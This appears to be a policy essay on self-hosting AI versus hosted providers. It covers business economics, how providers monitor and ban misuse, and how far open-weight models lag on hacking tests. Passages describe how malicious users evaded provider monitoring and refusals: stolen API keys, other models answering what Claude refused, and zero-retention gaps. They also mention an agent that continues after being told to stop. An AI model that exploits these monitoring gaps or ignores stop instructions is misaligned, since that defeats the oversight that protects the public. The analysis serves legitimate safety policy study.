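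Coase also had a counterexample in A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames with equipment built largely for GM's models. The two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging. Businessmen told Coase in the 1930s that a customer could protect both sides by buying the specialised equipment and leaving it in the supplier's plant. An AI customer can do something similar by keeping its own instructions, examples and test questions in a form that works with any model.

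### What happened when economists checked

One bad example doesn't refute the theory. *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (Monteverde and Teece, 1982) tested it on 133 components used by GM and Ford, estimating how a component's features affected the probability that the carmaker produced it in-house. Components that took more engineering effort to design were significantly more likely to be made in-house, and so were components that only one carmaker used.

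Monteverde and Teece's explanation is that a supplier that develops a complicated part learns a great deal at the carmaker's expense. The carmaker can't hand that knowledge to a rival supplier like "a book of blueprints", so the first supplier has an advantage in every later negotiation (from their conclusion, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers*, 2022). They added that this danger seemed to be absent in Japan, where carmakers and their suppliers cooperated closely.

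Later studies mostly agreed. Lafontaine and Slade reviewed seven studies of specialised knowledge and training, and six found that these made in-house production significantly more likely. The exception covered shoemakers running their own shops. All five results for specialised machinery also linked it to more in-house production, although only three were statistically significant. Lafontaine and Slade called the weight of the evidence "overwhelming".

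That verdict may be a little generous. Most of the studies measured specificity by asking managers and compared companies at a single moment, so they show only a correlation. A part might even need more engineering effort because the company had already decided to design it itself. In the theory, a specialised investment also causes trouble only when the contract has gaps, and hardly any of the studies tested the two together. In *GM vs. TCE*, Sykuta (2009) describes another of Coase's complaints, that many companies manage very specialised relationships through contracts alone.

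Contrary to the theory, a study of British manufacturers found that they were *less* likely to make an input themselves when its suppliers spent heavily on research. This result may matter more for AI than those that support the theory, because few suppliers have ever spent as heavily on research as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Lafontaine and Slade connect the result to a rival theory, in which a supplier that loses its independence also loses some of its reason to invest in new ideas.

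Another rival theory, from Langlois and Robertson's *Explaining Vertical Integration* (1989), is that companies make things themselves when a technology is so new that suppliers don't understand what their customers need. Most early American carmakers assembled parts from other companies, some of which had been making bicycle wheels or carriages. Ford began designing its own machine tools when it developed mass production, because explaining the new process to toolmakers would have taken too long. Ford's techniques soon spread to outside suppliers. Companies that enter an industry later can usually buy what the pioneer had to make.

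Most companies that consider training a model today are in the opposite position to Ford, because their suppliers understand the technology far better than they do. Cursor and Harvey are closer to Ford's position because they know how programmers and lawyers work, which a model developer might need years to learn.

### How factories gave up their power plants

A factory in 1880 made its own power, usually with a steam engine that turned belts and shafts. When electricity arrived, many factories added a generator. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in Manhattan in 1882, but for years his companies sold fewer central stations than small plants for individual factories, hotels and offices. US census figures show that in 1909 factories' own generators powered 64% of their electric motor capacity. By 1919 purchased electricity powered 57% of it.

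Central stations replaced factories' own generators because they were cheaper. Chicago's electricity company began installing large steam turbines in 1903, and these produced power much more cheaply than a small engine could. Central stations also supplied factories during the day, trams at rush hour and homes in the evening, so their machines sat idle less than a factory's own generator did.

Factories that switched came to depend on a single supplier, which the theory says they should have feared. But they had some protection, because from 1907 American states began setting up commissions to control what electricity companies charged and to make them serve the public. Klein and colleagues cite the economist Victor Goldberg, who treats such regulation as protecting a "right to be served". AI customers generally have no such right, as Windsurf's case shows.

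Some industries never switched completely to grid power. Paper mills and oil refineries need steam anyway, so they can generate electricity cheaply as a by-product. A few AI developers have recently gone back to generating their own electricity. xAI installed gas turbines at its Memphis data centre because it wanted power sooner than the grid could supply it. Langlois and Robertson describe companies in other fast-growing industries that start making an input themselves for the same reason, because suppliers can't expand quickly enough.

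### Computing went back and forth

Large companies bought their own mainframe computers in the 1960s and employed people to run them. In 1989 Eastman Kodak, the photography company, hired IBM to build and run a data centre. Other companies had outsourced their computing before, but Kodak was so large and well known that its decision made the practice respectable, and many followed.

Some firms that outsourced their technology regretted it and brought the work back in-house. In 2002 JPMorgan Chase gave IBM a seven-year technology contract worth about $5 billion. The bank cancelled it in 2004, after merging with Bank One, and took back about 4,000 workers. Its managers had decided that the larger bank could run its technology better itself.

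Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006, so new companies no longer needed to buy servers. Dropbox, which stores people's files, relied on Amazon's service as it grew. By 2016 it had moved about 90% of its users' data to its own equipment. It told investors in 2018 that the move had reduced its costs by almost $75 million over two years.

Dropbox was unusually well suited to this because storage was one of its biggest expenses and it could predict how much it would need. It kept using Amazon for some of the remaining data. The far smaller software company 37signals spent $3.2 million on cloud services in 2022 and then bought servers for about $700,000. It says it now saves nearly $2 million a year, but it keeps those servers in a data centre that another company runs. Both companies moved a large, steady and predictable part of their work back to their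 own machines.

### The presses that stayed

Newspapers usually owned their printing presses in the 1970s, while book publishers usually didn't. Klein and colleagues attributed the difference to how long each could wait for printing. A book publisher can use any printer in the country because a week's delay hardly matters. A daily newspaper needs a press nearby every night, which gives the owner of that press a lot of power over the paper. Magazines fell in between and tended to sign long contracts with printers.

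American newspapers' circulation has since fallen, which left spare printing capacity in most regions and made losing one printer less of a threat. As the theory would predict, many newspapers have closed their presses and now pay another company to print them.

Car bodies are a better example of work that has stayed in-house. Carmakers own the presses that stamp metal into body panels and the dies, the moulds that shape each panel. The dies for a Ford Mustang's panels are almost worthless to anyone but Ford. If another company owned them, Ford could press it for better terms, and that company could do the same to Ford when Ford needed panels in a hurry. GM still runs its own stamping plants a century after it bought Fisher Body.

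Very few AI assets are as specific to one company as a Mustang die. The chips in a company's data centre can run any model and have resale value. An open-weight model is the same for everyone who downloads it. The closest equivalent is a model post-trained on one company's own work, which is also the approach that worked best in the previous section's examples.

### A break-even calculation

The cost side of the decision can be written in one line. Suppose that in-house AI has a fixed cost of *F* a year for machines and staff, and that each million tokens costs *c* to process. (Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, and a typical one is a little shorter than an English word.) A provider charges *p* per million tokens for an equally good model. In-house AI is cheaper when the yearly volume, in millions of tokens, is above

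*F* / (*p* − *c*).

For illustration, a company might have a fixed cost of $3 million a year and a running cost of $1 per million tokens, while a provider charges $5 per million. The company would save $4 on every million tokens, so it would need to use 750 billion tokens a year to recover the fixed cost.

If the company also distrusts its provider and sees a 5% chance each year of being cut off, which would cost it $20 million, its expected loss is $1 million a year. In-house AI avoids that loss, so savings on tokens have to cover only $2 million of the fixed cost, and the break-even volume falls to 500 billion tokens.

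| Illustrative case | Break-even volume, tokens a year |
|---|---|
| $3 million fixed cost, $5 price, $1 running cost | 750 billion |
| The same, with a 5% yearly chance of a $20 million cut-off | 500 billion |
| The same cut-off risk, but a second provider limits the loss to $2 million | 725 billion |
| No cut-off risk, and the provider's price falls to $2.50 | 2 trillion |
| No cut-off risk, and both the price and the running cost fall by half | 1.5 trillion |

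The third row may explain why fear has led so few companies to leave their providers. Arranging a second provider removes most of the danger, as the June 2026 cut-off showed, and should cost much less than $3 million a year.

The volumes are also large. A company that processes 750 billion tokens a year must handle about 24,000 a second around the clock. If its staff work only 2,000 hours a year and the machines are idle the rest of the time, it must handle over 100,000 a second during working hours, which requires more machines. A provider can sell those idle hours to customers in other time zones, much as Chicago's power stations served the trams after the factories closed.

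In the first case, a company that uses 100 billion tokens a year would save only $400,000 by running its own model. The risk of a cut-off would have to justify the other $2.6 million. If that risk is 5% a year, a cut-off would have to cost the company $52 million. A hospital network or a defence ministry might reasonably estimate its losses that high, but a shoe retailer probably wouldn't.

Prices vary so much that $5 is realistic for some models and far too high for others. In late 2025, Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5 was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. DeepSeek charged about 28 cents and 42 cents for V3.2. If three-quarters of a company's tokens were input, it would have paid an average of $10 per million tokens for Opus and about 32 cents for V3.2.

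At $10, the break-even volume falls to 333 billion tokens. But nobody can download Opus, so a company that leaves Anthropic to run an open-weight model should compare its costs with what a provider charges for that model. If the provider charges 32 cents and the company spends $1 to run the same tokens itself, it will lose money at any volume. It could lower its costs by keeping its machines nearly as busy as a provider's, but few companies have enough work for that.

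Most of the savings that companies attribute to open-weight models therefore come from the choice of model. Companies can get these savings without hosting anything, as OpenRouter's customers do, so they need another reason to self-host.

### What to expect at each level

The theory predicts that organisations will stay with hosted APIs for ordinary office work, because there are several good suppliers, switching costs are moderate, and the suppliers do more research than any customer could. Rules that burden only providers would make this less likely.

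Closed models installed in a customer's own data centre will probably become more common in banks and government departments. This arrangement resembles Coase's example of a customer's equipment in its supplier's factory, except that here the supplier's property is on the customer's premises. It keeps secret data on site but does little to ease the customer's fear of being cut off from the model.

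Self-hosting should appeal most to organisations that either have a lot of steady work, like Dropbox, or can't legally or safely send their data out. Some that start for other reasons will probably give up when their chips need replacing. A company with changing needs will often run routine work on its own machines and send difficult questions to a provider.

The car studies are most relevant to post-training. A company has the strongest reason to train a model itself when the work requires knowledge that it would otherwise have to teach a supplier, especially one that might become a competitor. That describes a small number of software and financial companies very well, though even they don't need to own the machines.

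Very few organisations should pretrain a general model. In *Enterprises will deploy inference in-house — if they can* (2026), Uptime Institute expects companies to treat language models like other business software, which they buy from a vendor or take from an open-source project. Governments may be exceptions, because they could regard losing access in a crisis as much worse than any financial loss.

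Small models for narrow jobs are more practical to train from scratch. In *Project Greenhouse* (2026), Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues at the University of Waterloo pretrained a model that sorts search results by relevance, using no more than a handful of chips for most of their experiments. The model was competitive with similar tools built on other people's weights. They thought it would be unreasonable to try to match the leading developers at general tasks such as coding. A model that only sorts search results adds almost nothing to frontier risk.

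### Where AI is unlike a printing press

A model may fall behind in months, unlike a press, which can work for decades. Suppose a company spends $2 million on post-training. If the model stays useful for five years, the work costs $400,000 a year and, at the prices in the first example, breaks even at 100 billion tokens a year. If a better model replaces it after eight months, the work costs $3 million a year and the break-even volume is back at 750 billion. Harvey's first legal model lost its advantage to general-purpose models in about this way.

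Hold-up is also less serious because models age quickly. A customer that loses access to the best model today can expect to find an equally good one elsewhere soon, so a provider can't exploit that customer for years as the owner of a unique press could. This gives companies another reason to be patient with their providers.

The other difference favours in-house AI. A factory that wanted its own electricity had to buy a generator, but anyone can copy published weights at almost no cost. The economies of scale that closed the factories' power plants still apply to running a model, but a company that downloads Kimi K3 benefits from Moonshot's spending on development without repeating it. This advantage lasts only as long as developers keep publishing their weights.

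Companies can also copy an open-weight model and keep it on a disk as cheap insurance while they buy hosted AI, much as hospitals buy electricity from the grid but keep a generator in case it fails. A company would still need chips to run the model in an emergency, and if a government had just cut off a whole continent, thousands of other companies would be trying to rent the same chips. An organisation worried about that would have to own some machines in advance, and it would then be tempted to use them even without an emergency.

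A company that gives up in-house AI and returns to a provider may still have the weights of every model it trained, whereas a factory that closed its power plant sold or scrapped the generator. If the weights are in storage that nobody checks any more, a thief can copy them and nothing will be missing.

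## What do providers see and stop, and what is lost when customers leave?

How much oversight is lost when customers bring their AI in-house depends mostly on who they are. Anthropic and OpenAI have caught spies, fraudsters and extortionists using their models. If people like these switch to models on their own machines, no provider will be looking for them. Much less is lost when an accounting firm switches, because the provider was mostly seeing routine work such as tax returns.

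Honest customers' use still needs monitoring, because their passwords get stolen and their AI agents make mistakes. A company that runs its own models can watch for both problems, but it has to set up the monitoring and will see only what happens on its own systems.

### How central monitoring works

In central monitoring, a provider inspects requests and accounts to find and stop misuse. This begins with automatic classifiers, the simplest of which compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. This matching accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic sent to the American clearing house for such material between January and June (Anthropic, 2026).

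Other classifiers judge the text of a request or answer, and some can block it immediately. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets out the rules for the company's strongest models, these real-time classifiers check all traffic, even from customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic from storing anything.

Providers often can't recognise misuse from a single request. Anthropic found a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau using Claude to buy foreign equipment, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager asked for price quotes, supplier lists and tender documents. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an honest buyer might want any of these. Storing requests for 30 days, as Anthropic does by default for its strongest models, makes such a buyer easier to recognise.

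Providers also look at the account itself, including where it connects from and whether it shares equipment with accounts they have banned. Anthropic linked a reseller of Claude access to a group of banned accounts in this way.

Human investigators take over when a case looks serious. They review what the account has been doing, search public sources for matching activity and try to work out who is behind it. Some cases begin with an outside tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, where a Russian speaker was using Claude to write material for a local radio station.

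The provider can then ban the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, more than sixteen times the 690,000 it reported for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Most of the banned users were presumably not spies. Anthropic also bans accounts opened from countries it doesn't serve, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, and one person can hold many accounts. For example, one person in rural Bangladesh used 29 accounts to write fake political news with Claude.

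Some bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users appealed 398,000 times and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. A business that depends on Claude has reason to worry about being banned by mistake, even though this rate covers only people who appealed.

Finally, a provider can tell others what it has found. A studio in China used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, it used over 4,700 of these profiles to talk to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so only someone who could see the whole operation could recognize the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts, gave Apple and Google details to help them identify the apps, and warned the other AI companies whose models the studio was using.

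### What monitoring has caught

The most systematic evidence is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), in which Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the actions in a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattack methods, and recorded 13,873 matches.

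Most attackers used Claude to prepare attacks. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used it to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to another inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

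This probably reflects a real change in what attackers were doing. Their use of Claude for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) fell by 8.6%, while their use of it to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. But Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They also included only the banned accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify. The two percentages therefore describe only attackers whom Anthropic caught and understood, and the ones it missed could be better or worse.

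Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) makes a good case for looking at more than single requests. The least skilled attackers in the study used about 16 different methods on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of methods no longer helps much in identifying who is dangerous. The most dangerous users stood out because they had built systems in which the model carried out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

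Anthropic had found an operation like this in mid-September 2025. A group that it attributes to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Each task looked legitimate by itself, but Anthropic eventually detected the group from its sustained activity.

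Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, informed victims and worked with the authorities. Its monitoring had not caught the attacks in time to prevent every intrusion, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms that a handful succeeded. Still, it's hard to see who else could have connected attacks on 30 organisations to one group so quickly.

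Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including election manipulation and weapons design. None of the cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except one case of distillation, the copying of a model's abilities. The five biological cases matter most for frontier risk, and two of them show how much a provider's refusals can achieve.

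In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Scientists can use such work to develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the applicants meant harm, but they planned to do the research at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

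Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days. Its developers had also set up other companies' models to answer questions Claude would refuse, and the chikungunya research continued. The classifier had blocked Claude from helping the scientists with that application, but they could still ask elsewhere.

The other case went better. A researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had to use Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. That is the company's judgement of its own product, but a provider that can restrict someone to weak models can limit the help they get.

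In one OpenAI case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Investigators found matching hashtags and memes online, but hardly anyone had looked at them. The most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

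The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and claimed that the teams had tried DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says the company could not confirm this. OpenAI learned of the local models only because the user still used ChatGPT to edit the reports.

### What the record leaves out

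Nobody knows what proportion of misuse providers detect. Anthropic learns about some of its false alarms because customers banned by mistake can appeal, but appeals don't reveal the misuse it misses. The sixteenfold rise in bans could mean that misuse has increased, that detection has improved, or that many more people now use Claude.

Providers also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, and it withheld the names of the biological institutions and agents. It also has a commercial interest in some of its conclusions. The biological cases support its argument that providers need to store customers' data, a practice many customers resent. I trust the reports more because Anthropic admits that a banned operator returned within days and that its classifiers let some worrying research on toxins through.

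Some customers' contracts prevent the provider from storing anything. Under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention, the company keeps neither requests nor answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety systems the company was using for these customers judged each interaction separately, so they could miss a pattern spread across several. Anthropic saw the consequences after it banned the operator in the chikungunya case, when the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that had contracts of this kind.

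OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, a system it previewed in August 2026. Automated checks look for patterns in records that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores in encrypted form while the customer holds the keys. If the checks find a problem, OpenAI learns only its type and severity. It can then act against the account, but its staff can't read the requests unless the customer agrees to share them.

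Unlike Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, this sends a signal to somebody outside the customer's company, so it looks safer if the customer's own staff are the problem. But OpenAI would have to decide whether to cut off a hospital or a bank without seeing what its employees had written, and it might reasonably hesitate.

Public authorities depend on what the companies pass on to them. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia for possibly furthering violence. A human reviewer examined the account, and OpenAI closed it. The company did not inform the police because, as it later told the Canadian government, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

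Police allege that the teenager killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The police confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted them after the attack. OpenAI then discovered that it had missed a second account opened by the teenager. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the company has since changed its rules so that it would refer a similar case to the police.

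We can't know whether a warning would have prevented the killings. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child-abuse images, but it let the company set its own threshold for reporting in this case, and the police could not investigate an account they didn't know about. A provider's ability to see misuse protects the public much less if the police never learn of it.

### Why it matters who leaves

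Suppose providers have 1,000 malicious accounts and detect 60% of them. The true rate is unknown, so this one is only illustrative. If 5% of the malicious users leave to run their own models, 50 accounts disappear and providers lose 30 detections. If 40% leave, providers lose 240 detections.

In general, the number of lost detections is

*M* × *s* × *d*,

where *M* is the number of malicious accounts, *s* is the share of them that leaves, and *d* is the share of those leavers that the provider would have caught. The number of honest customers isn't in the formula. A million accountants could leave without changing the result.

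| Who leaves | Accounts that leave | Share the provider would have caught | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of malicious users | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| 40% of malicious users | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| 40%, mostly skilled users who are hard to catch | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| 40%, mostly users who keep getting caught | 400 | 90% | 360 |

The third row is the most worrying, although it doesn't have the largest number. Skilled attackers can run their own models more easily than others can, and they are probably harder to catch. If they left, the provider would detect 520 accounts, down from 600. Its published record would look almost as good as before, even though 400 malicious users had moved to models that no provider was monitoring.

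When a malicious user leaves, the provider can no longer detect their crimes, but detection would not always have stopped them. The Chinese espionage group had already broken into some of its targets, and the operator in the chikungunya case came back. A malicious user who leaves may also have to use a less capable model. But some downloaded models will help with requests that Claude would refuse, particularly once somebody has removed their safeguards.

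Malicious users are likely to leave at a higher rate than honest ones. Both may save money by changing models, but malicious users also escape refusals and bans. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) noted that the company was increasingly dealing with people who seemed to be using several models.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that within a year "threat actors will run their AI models locally" and that providers' reports would no longer show what they were doing. Eighteen months later, he looks partly right. Some malicious users run their own models, but many others went to great trouble in 2026 to keep using Claude, presumably because it was better than the models they could download.

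Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could easily tell if Schneier's prediction was coming true, because people who switch completely to local models leave no record for them to find and so don't appear in their reports. The companies can still see someone who uses both their models and a local one, like the user in the Takaichi case.

Honest companies that self-host are to blame for little of this, though they might slightly help criminals by adding to demand for software that makes local models easy to run.

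### What honest customers' traffic is good for

Some malicious accounts belong to honest companies, although the calculation treats them all as belonging to malicious people. To use a hosted model, a company's software sends the provider an API key, a secret code that works like a password. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took such keys from several companies and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

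Another hacker spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, using only stolen keys. The hacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, according to Anthropic. The keys' owners paid for the computing, and the attacks appeared to come from them.

If an honest company leaves its provider, it loses a second party that might notice such a theft. But it also no longer has a key to a frontier model that someone could steal. A hacker who breaks into a self-hosting company can use its chips and its model without any provider watching, but could have downloaded the same open-weight model anyway. So I don't think it's obvious that leaving increases the risk from stolen access.

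The argument about dishonest employees is stronger. A chemist at a drug company might use the company's account to ask about nerve agents, and the provider's classifiers might flag the questions when the chemist's manager would not recognise the danger. A company that runs its own model will catch this only if it has a suitable filter and somebody who understands the warnings. Drug companies may well have such people, but most employers don't.

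AI agents can also cause problems that no one intended. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. A provider that noticed this in one customer's traffic could look for it in other customers' traffic and correct the model for everyone.

A large provider is more likely than a single customer to notice rare faults. If an agent does something dangerous once in every million tasks, a company that gives it 50,000 tasks a year should expect to see the fault once in 20 years, and might then dismiss it as a freak event. A provider with 10,000 customers of that size would handle 500 million tasks a year and could see the fault about 500 times.

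The first signs of a loss of human control might be small incidents of this kind, so honest customers' traffic could be valuable even if it contained no crime. The evidence that providers use traffic to find such incidents is thinner than the evidence on misuse, because the threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly all about misuse by people. A provider also learns little from a customer whose records it can't keep or examine.

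### What a firm's own logs can replace

For some purposes, a self-hosting company's own logs are more useful than a provider's monitoring, and for others they are a poor substitute.

| Task | Provider's monitoring | The firm's own logs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a harmful request | Classifiers that draw on misuse by many customers | A filter that the firm must choose and maintain |
| Find out who sent it and why | Often sees only an account | Can identify the employee and ask |
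| Notice a stolen password | Can compare the traffic with known attackers | Can compare it with working hours, devices and other systems |
| Connect an attack on several organisations | Possible if the attacker uses the provider's model | Very unlikely without outside help |
| Spot a rare fault in a model | Can combine evidence from many customers | May never see the fault twice |
| Stop a dishonest employee | Can close the account | Can suspend or dismiss the person, or call the police |
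| Stop a dishonest organisation | Can ban it | Nobody outside sees the logs |

Large companies already do some of this. The customers who helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, including the largest American banks, told Anthropic that they had long monitored their staff for insider threats but wanted better monitoring of AI agents. The banks have whole departments for monitoring staff, and could probably replace most of what a provider does to protect them from their own employees and from thieves. But a twelve-person company that downloads a model to save money might never check its logs.

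The bank would still not see what happens elsewhere. If a criminal group used the same method against five banks, each might see one odd request and ignore it. The banks could share their findings, as providers sometimes do, but they would first need to remove confidential information, and someone would have to organise the sharing.

Logs are no use when an organisation approves of what its staff are doing. The dating studio knew that its profiles were fake, and the operators of the platform in the chikungunya case knew why Claude was refusing its users. In another of Anthropic's cases, a defence researcher in China used Claude to build software that ranks which radars and missile sites to attack first, and at one point set the default targets to sites in Taiwan. The researcher had also connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic banned the Claude accounts,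 but it could not switch off the self-hosted model, and any logs that model keeps belong to the people who wanted the software.

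## How dangerous are the models that anyone can download?

Anthropic could not switch off the defence researcher's self-hosted model, so the danger depended on what that model could do. Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. In tests during the second half of 2026, open-weight models took over a simulated company network and turned published software fixes into working attacks. Researchers know far less about how much such a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

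The safeguards on downloadable models do little to stop a determined user. A bank that downloads one doesn't directly make this worse. Demand from businesses probably leads developers to publish stronger models than they otherwise would, but the effect of self-hosting alone looks small.

### How researchers measure the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers usually measure it by taking an open-weight model's score on a test and finding the first closed model that scored at least as high.

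*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from an American company, was about six months behind.

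The lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so an average over several months is more useful than a figure for one day. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. The group's October 2025 estimate, reported in *Open-weight models*, was three months. A difference of one month may mean very little, though. On the group's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, but the ranges of plausible scores overlap.

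Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can finish and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. For closed models, that length has doubled every 5.5 months, so the best ones can finish tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). For open-weight models, it has doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

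It would be unwise to count on open models catching up with the frontier. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on a single index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe it, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, the open model Kimi was 93 days behind.

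The choice of tests matters at least as much as the method. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one fixed set of benchmarks because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Once every good model gets nearly full marks on a test, it can't show which is better. Developers may also train on public test questions, sometimes by accident.

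*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrates both problems. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model scored 98.6% on one set of school mathematics problems, compared with 99.5% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public test of fixing software, compared with 90% for Mythos Preview, and 42% on a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, compared with 80%.

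Part of that last gap may exist only because the private test is harder. But the pattern holds across 17 benchmarks, where open-weight models were about 8 to 10 months behind on private tests in 2026 and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A company choosing a model for its own work should probably trust the private tests more, since its work won't be in anyone's training data.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones tend to be a little longer for hacking than for general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure for October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated 4 to 7 months in July. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 lagged less at hacking, where it matched a closed model from February 2026, than overall,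 where it matched one from December 2025.

| Source | Published | What the tests measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
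| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

These estimates all compare an open-weight model with closed models that the public or testers could use. Developers may have had stronger models in private for some time, as Raschka notes, so open-weight models are probably further behind the real frontier than these estimates show.

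### What the models can do in a cyberattack

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest would usually need someone with at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

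The second test was an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and usually stalled around step 11. V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude model. Together the two tests gave the lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

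The open-weight models were also cheaper. One full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could use it on about 70 networks for the price of one Claude attempt, so the attacker wouldn't need to succeed often.

These tests can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. The simulated network has no security staff, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a good result only shows that a model could attack a badly defended company. But AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full abilities. It also regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

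Open-weight models improved quickly after that. In late July, the two governments' institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the same 32-step network attack on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone had given it access.

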